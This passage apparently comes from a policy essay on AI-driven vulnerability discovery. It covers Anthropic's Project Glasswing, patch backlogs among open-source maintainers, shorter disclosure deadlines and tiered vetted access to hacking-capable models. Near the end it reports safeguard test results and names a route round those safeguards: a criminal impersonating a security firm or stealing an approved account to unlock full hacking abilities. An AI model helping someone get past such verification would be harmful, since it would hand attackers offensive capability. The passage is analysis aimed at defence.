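Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, after the December test, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said organisations must reassess their resilience now. If open-weight models follow GPT-6 Astra by four to seven months, they will match it between January and April 2027. An organisation that acts on this advice would then have one to four months to prepare, which is enough to install overdue patches and test its backups, but probably not to replace a control system. To replace one in time, it would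 have had to start when researchers first described the threat, in 2024 or earlier.

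## Project Glasswing and the gap between finding flaws and fixing them

On 7 April 2026, under Project Glasswing, Anthropic let about 50 organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was keeping from the public. The aim was for these organisations, which included Amazon Web Services, Cisco and Microsoft, to repair important software before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic also used the model to search for flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code runs much of the internet.

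By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Finding flaws had become so easy that progress now depended on how fast people could check, report and repair them. Open-source maintainers had repaired only a small fraction of the flaws Anthropic had reported, and the argument over whether the programme works is mostly about this low repair rate.

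### From discovery to installation

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found it and wrote an attack that exploited it. An attacker could have used the flaw to forge the certificates that prove a website's identity and set up a fake bank site that looked genuine.

A new discovery starts as a *candidate*, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the problem. If the firm succeeds, it rates the flaw's severity and writes a report, which goes privately to the software's maintainers. They have to find the cause, change the code without breaking anything else, and release a patch. wolfSSL's maintainers had done all this by May.

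The last step is installation. A company that builds wolfSSL into its routers, for example, has to put the new version into an update, and the routers' owners have to install that update. Anthropic (2026) publishes counts on its disclosure dashboard for every step up to the patch, but warns that a released patch may not be widely installed. Installation was the step that failed before the WannaCry attack, and no public count of it exists for Glasswing.

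### What happened to the open-source flaws

The table tracks the flaws that Anthropic found in open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which recorded the dashboard's figures at the time.

| Step | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates that people had checked | 1,752 (serious ones only) | 6,376 |
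| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 in 281 projects | 5,087 in 680 projects |
| Reports sent without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had patched doubled from 6 to 12 per cent, but the number still unpatched tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458. Between the two dates, maintainers received reports of about 149 flaws a week and patched about 23. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent them nothing more.

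This calculation probably overstates the problem. Some of the 4,458 are not real flaws, since Anthropic sent most of its reports without an independent check, and some arrived too recently for anyone to have fixed them. Still, patching would have to speed up more than sixfold just to keep pace with the reports.

There is also a backlog of flaws waiting to be reported. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 candidates by November, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 flaws to maintainers by this route. Some of the rest were duplicates or already known to the maintainers. Others are flaws that Anthropic and the firms have not had time to report, so the maintainers may not know they exist.

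### Is it a failure?

VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, has followed the programme since April. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), its researcher Patrick Garrity compared the 37,966 candidates with the 217 flaws labelled "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger and called the result "a staggering failure". In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier had complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that there was "something fishy about the data".

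The ledger had 7,349 entries in November. Most reveal very little, although VulnCheck describes these flaws as "made public". Anthropic puts the details of each flaw through a hash function and publishes the resulting fingerprint, so that it can later prove what it knew without revealing the flaw now. It gives maintainers a disclosure window before it publishes the details, and readers learn which program is affected only when that window has closed.

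The figure of 217 also leaves out many repairs. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked VulnCheck's numbers against the dashboard and noted that Anthropic counts 629 patches there, including those from maintainers who never answered its report. The dashboard's count was 421 in September, according to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, so it rose by 208 between early September and early November. VulnCheck's most damaging claim is that maintainers fixed only 15 more flaws in that period, while Anthropic added nearly 12,000 candidates, but the 15 is the increase in flaws labelled "fixed" in the ledger.

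Garrity suspects that Anthropic let AI compile the ledger without checking it enough. That suspicion is fair, since two of the company's own counts of repairs differ almost threefold, but it doesn't show that repairs have stopped.

The choice of denominator matters even more. Dividing 217 by 37,966 gives 0.6 per cent, but Anthropic had not told maintainers about most of those candidates, so they were unlikely to have fixed them. Dividing 629 patches by 5,087 reported flaws gives 12 per cent, which is a fairer measure of how well maintainers are keeping up. Dividing the same 629 patches by all 37,966 candidates gives 1.7 per cent, which covers the whole process from a model flagging a possible flaw to a patch.

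VulnCheck also points to 1,654 entries marked as duplicates, up from two in September. Anthropic defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of its own findings, so the jump is evidence of poor sorting at Anthropic. Garrity instead takes it as proof of his warning that other people would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. The poor sorting also left maintainers with extra reports to read. In October Anthropic had sent them nearly 5,000 unchecked reports. By November it was counting only 3,225, mainly because it had found that many of them described the same flaws.

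### What the other counts can show

Anthropic says that outside firms confirmed 94.2 per cent of the candidates they checked. They checked only 17 per cent of all candidates, prioritising those that looked most serious, so the rate may not hold for the others. The confirmed candidates also include bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers do not intend to fix, perhaps because no attacker could reach that part of the program. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure.

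Claude also tends to overstate how serious a flaw is. In May, outside experts agreed with its rating of high or critical in 62 per cent of cases. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer by September, Claude put 91.5 per cent in the top two categories, while maintainers put 51.3 per cent there. When nearly every flaw is rated serious, the ratings give maintainers little help in deciding which reports to read first.

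Garrity has also found 442 entries credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws. They make up about 0.5 per cent of this year's entries. That share is a poor guide to their importance, because a flaw in OpenSSL, which secures a large part of the internet, counts the same as one in a program with a hundred users. Anthropic's entries include a critical flaw in OpenSSL and serious ones in the Linux and FreeBSD operating systems.

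Attackers are known to have exploited two of the 442 flaws. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) identifies them as one in Ghost, a publishing system, and one in Rejetto's file server. Garrity infers from the low number that the flaws are not very useful to attackers. But the number would also be low if users had patched the flaws before anyone attacked them, or if spy agencies were exploiting them unnoticed. As with the year 2000 bug, limited visible damage proves little by itself. Comparing these flaws with similar ones that other people found would be more informative.

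In October Anthropic announced that its partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, and that its own open-source searches had added 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated high or critical. Only some partners answered the survey, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be at least five times higher.

Partners such as Cisco repair their own products privately, and those repairs do not appear in the ledger. VulnCheck's count therefore covers only the part of Glasswing that outsiders can see, which is probably the slowest part. But the figure of 129,000 does not measure repairs, and outsiders cannot check it. Schneier's complaint that Anthropic asks people to trust it applies much more to this figure than to the open-source ones.

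There is good evidence from individual partners. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with an earlier Claude model two versions before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and judged that the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. One release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. Anthropic chose to publicise these successes, so they show what a well-staffed company can do but don't show what most partners have done.

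Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the low number of open-source patches. It was still early in the 90-day disclosure window, some maintainers had fixed flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were already overloaded. The first reason was sound in May, six weeks after the launch, but it no longer explains all the delay, because some serious flaws had gone past 90 days by November. The second still seems sound, given the gap between 217 and 629. The third is close to VulnCheck's criticism. Anthropic and VulnCheck agree that flaws arrive faster than people can deal with them, but they disagree about how much credit Anthropic deserves for finding them.

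### Why fixing is slower than finding

Finding software flaws now depends mostly on computing power. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that AI models found fewer than 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic test, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. A company can double its search by running twice as many copies of a model, but it has no such way to add people who understand a twenty-year-old image library well enough to fix it.

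Those people have to decide whether a report is right, and AI reports can be convincing when they are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" flaws from Mythos in May. Hours of checking showed that only one was a real vulnerability, and its severity was low. By November he had received 45 reports from Anthropic. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives the results for the first 34: nineteen were not vulnerabilities, six were real but minor, and nine awaited a decision. One project can't represent all 680, but the share of curl reports found to be real so far is far below 94 per cent.

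Too many reports can reduce the number of repairs. Suppose a volunteer has ten hours a week for security, and needs one hour to check a report and four to fix a real flaw (these numbers are invented). If two reports arrive and both describe real flaws, the volunteer spends two hours checking and eight fixing, and repairs both. If ten arrive and only two describe real flaws, checking them takes all ten hours and leaves no time for repairs. By May, several maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

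Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, according to Anthropic's May update. That average presumably covers only patched flaws, so it would leave out the slowest cases. In May, 455 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported were still unpatched.

Companies fix flaws much faster when the code is their own. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a tool for finding and fixing flaws, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, with a model less capable than Mythos Preview. These customers have paid engineers and can change the code as soon as they agree on a fix. An outsider who reports a flaw has to persuade someone who may be maintaining the code in their spare time.

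AI can also write patches, and Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where possible. This saves time, but a person who knows the program is still needed. Even the winning system in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge wrote some patches that passed the tests but were wrong. A maintainer who accepts a bad patch may break the software for millions of users.

Checking reports before sending them seems to help. Cornelißen's own small programme uses AI to look for flaws in open-source software. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, with proof for each, and maintainers have fixed 96 of them (80 per cent). That is nearly as many as Anthropic's open-source effort had got fixed by May, and maintainers had far less to read. But Cornelißen has a stake in the comparison, and it is much easier to take care over 120 reports than over 5,000.

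In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, which sends reports straight from its models to projects that ask for them. This avoids the shortage of human checkers by leaving the checking to maintainers. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) describes the service as suitable for projects that already keep up with their verified reports. Projects that are falling behind need help most, but they are better off without it.

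### A growing stock of known flaws

A flaw that nobody knows about is dangerous only if somebody finds it. Once it has been reported, attackers have more ways to learn about it. A thief could steal the list of reported flaws, or another AI model could find the same flaw. The patch is also a risk, because an attacker can use it to work out the flaw, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's fixes.

Anthropic reports that different people are finding the same flaws more often as AI improves. Eighteen of the flaws whose details it had published by September already had patches before it reported them. When flaws are rediscovered more often, there is less time to fix them before an attacker finds them. Suppose an attacker has a 2 per cent chance each month of independently finding a particular flaw. The flaw then has a 94 per cent chance of staying private for three months, but only a 51 per cent chance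 if the monthly figure is 20 per cent.

This is why Anthropic and Google are shortening their deadlines. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers who receive a report from January 2027 onward will have 30 days to fix serious flaws and 45 to fix others, instead of 90. Anthropic will wait another 30 days before publishing serious flaws that are already overdue.

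Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has gone further. Since November it has published the details of a flaw after 90 days whether or not there is a patch, and it no longer allows an extra month for users to install one. It will cut the deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that the team now assumes as a rough rule that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as a patch appears. If so, keeping the details secret for another month mostly gives users a false sense of security.

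In the example above, a 30-day deadline raises the chance that a flaw stays private from 51 to 80 per cent, but that helps only if the patch is ready by then. A large company can move engineers onto the problem, but a volunteer who couldn't meet a 90-day deadline will miss a 30-day one too. Publication then gives attackers the details while every user is still exposed. Users would at least know about the flaw, and some could switch off the affected feature.

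Anthropic allows for this to some extent by agreeing to a longer timetable for software that is hard to update, such as that in critical infrastructure, and by promising not to send a project more than it can handle. Project Zero allows extra time only in rare cases, such as flaws in hardware. This is partly because it now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate over each one. For volunteer projects, it would be better to send help along with the deadline.

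The volume of reports is also weakening the custom of reporting flaws privately. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public. This saves Stenberg time and is probably worthwhile for minor flaws, but a maintainer can't be certain a flaw is minor until someone has examined it.

### Which defenders to help first

For its first 50 partners, Anthropic chose organisations whose software many others depend on. One fix to Microsoft's software or the Linux operating system can protect millions of computers whose owners have never heard of Glasswing.

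In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in 15 countries to Project Glasswing, CyberScoop reported. After that, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* gave priority to more providers of essential infrastructure, maintainers of critical open-source software, and safety testers. By then Anthropic had recognised that finding flaws was no longer the main problem, and it planned to shift its support towards disclosing and fixing them and getting the patches installed.

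*Beyond Glasswing*, by Ee and Kraprayoon, divides the wider problem into triage, translation and distribution. Triage means deciding which defenders need help most urgently. Translation means turning what a model can do into a tool ordinary staff can use. Distribution means getting that tool to the people who need it, including "trailing-edge" hospitals and utilities.

Planners deciding which organisations to help first need to consider both how much harm an attack on each would do and what each could do with the help before the buffer ends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that open-weight models will catch up in six months. A company that supplies software to 300 hospitals can find and repair its flaws in two months, and the hospitals can install the update in three more, so helping the supplier first would protect all 300 in time. If one of those hospitals were given the model directly,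 it would need a year to hire and train somebody to use it, which would be too late to protect anyone.

Early access to a hacking model would not help some of the most exposed organisations. If a water company's pumps run on software from a supplier that has gone out of business, no patch is coming, and the company usually has no source code for a model to search. Money and engineers could help it disconnect the pumps from the internet. An organisation's priority for help should therefore not depend on how soon it gets access to a model.

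Anthropic has made its most visible progress in translation. Since August, business customers have been able to use Claude Security to search their code with a newer model, Claude Mythos 5. They receive a list of flaws, each with a type, severity, confidence rating and suggested fix, and a person has to approve every patch. Anthropic is also building the model into other companies' security products. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that customers get only the results and cannot ask the model to write an attack. A firm can therefore offer the tool to many people it would not trust with the model itself, and the tool takes less skill to use.

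How much a project benefits from aid still depends heavily on the resources it already has. In August, Anthropic set up a fund with $35 million of credits for open-source projects to use its models to patch live flaws, automate repairs and design out whole classes of attack. "Credits are not maintainers," TNW observed, since only a project with people to spare can use them. Anthropic also supports Alpha-Omega, an Open Source Security Foundation project that helps maintainers process reports, which is closer to what they lack. If maintainers' time is the bottleneck, paying one more maintainer would probably protect more users than producing another thousand reports.

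### How widely to share a dangerous tool

Drew Todd (2026) reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged Glasswing into its existing scheme for security professionals in October. The new version has three levels of access. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most security work because a defender testing a system may type the same request as an attacker. Approved users get a model with fewer blocks.

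- *Defense Access* is for work such as analysing malicious software and responding to incidents.
- *Red Team Access* adds authorised attacks on a customer's own systems.
- *Specialized Access* has the fewest safeguards and is for a small number of verified organisations that test safety systems.

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 hacking tasks. For users without approval, the safeguards blocked every task at the first request. For users with Defense Access, they blocked 46. For users with Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, as many as it did with no safeguards. At the Red Team level, the only protection against misuse is the decision about whom to approve. A criminal who tricks Anthropic into approving a fake security firm, or who steals a real firm's password, can use the model's full hacking abilities.

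OpenAI follows the same principle with its own vetted access programme, but it has been more willing to release its models widely. It released GPT-5.5 to the public although the model was about as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, and it reserved only the most advanced cyber abilities of GPT-6 Astra for approved defenders. A small security firm or a town council can therefore start with the public model and apply for more access, even if it is not important enough for a company to invite.

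Wider access helps more defenders, but it also gives attackers more accounts to target. If each approved organisation had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of letting the tool fall into the wrong hands, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be about 5 per cent with Glasswing's first 50 partners, 18 per cent with 200, and over 99 per cent with 5,000. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented and the calculation assumes that leaks are independent, but under any realistic assumptions the risk would grow with the number of organisations. A company that approves thousands of defenders should expect some misuse and needs to be able to spot it and cut off the account.

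How much a leak matters depends on how soon attackers would have the capability anyway. If a strong open-weight model is two years away, a stolen account gives a criminal a large advantage, so it makes sense to limit access to a small group. If the model is only four months away, the criminal gains little by stealing, while every defender left out loses time. The measured lags for hacking are four to seven months, which favours wide access, at least to tools that provide patches and alerts but do not write attacks.

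In October 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for what it calls the "defender's window", which is close in meaning to Toner's adaptation buffer. Both companies have tried to use that period well by bringing in more defenders. Approving another thousand takes a few weeks, but if those defenders use the models to send maintainers another hundred thousand reports, the backlog will grow faster than before, and more known flaws will be unpatched when the window closes than when it opened.
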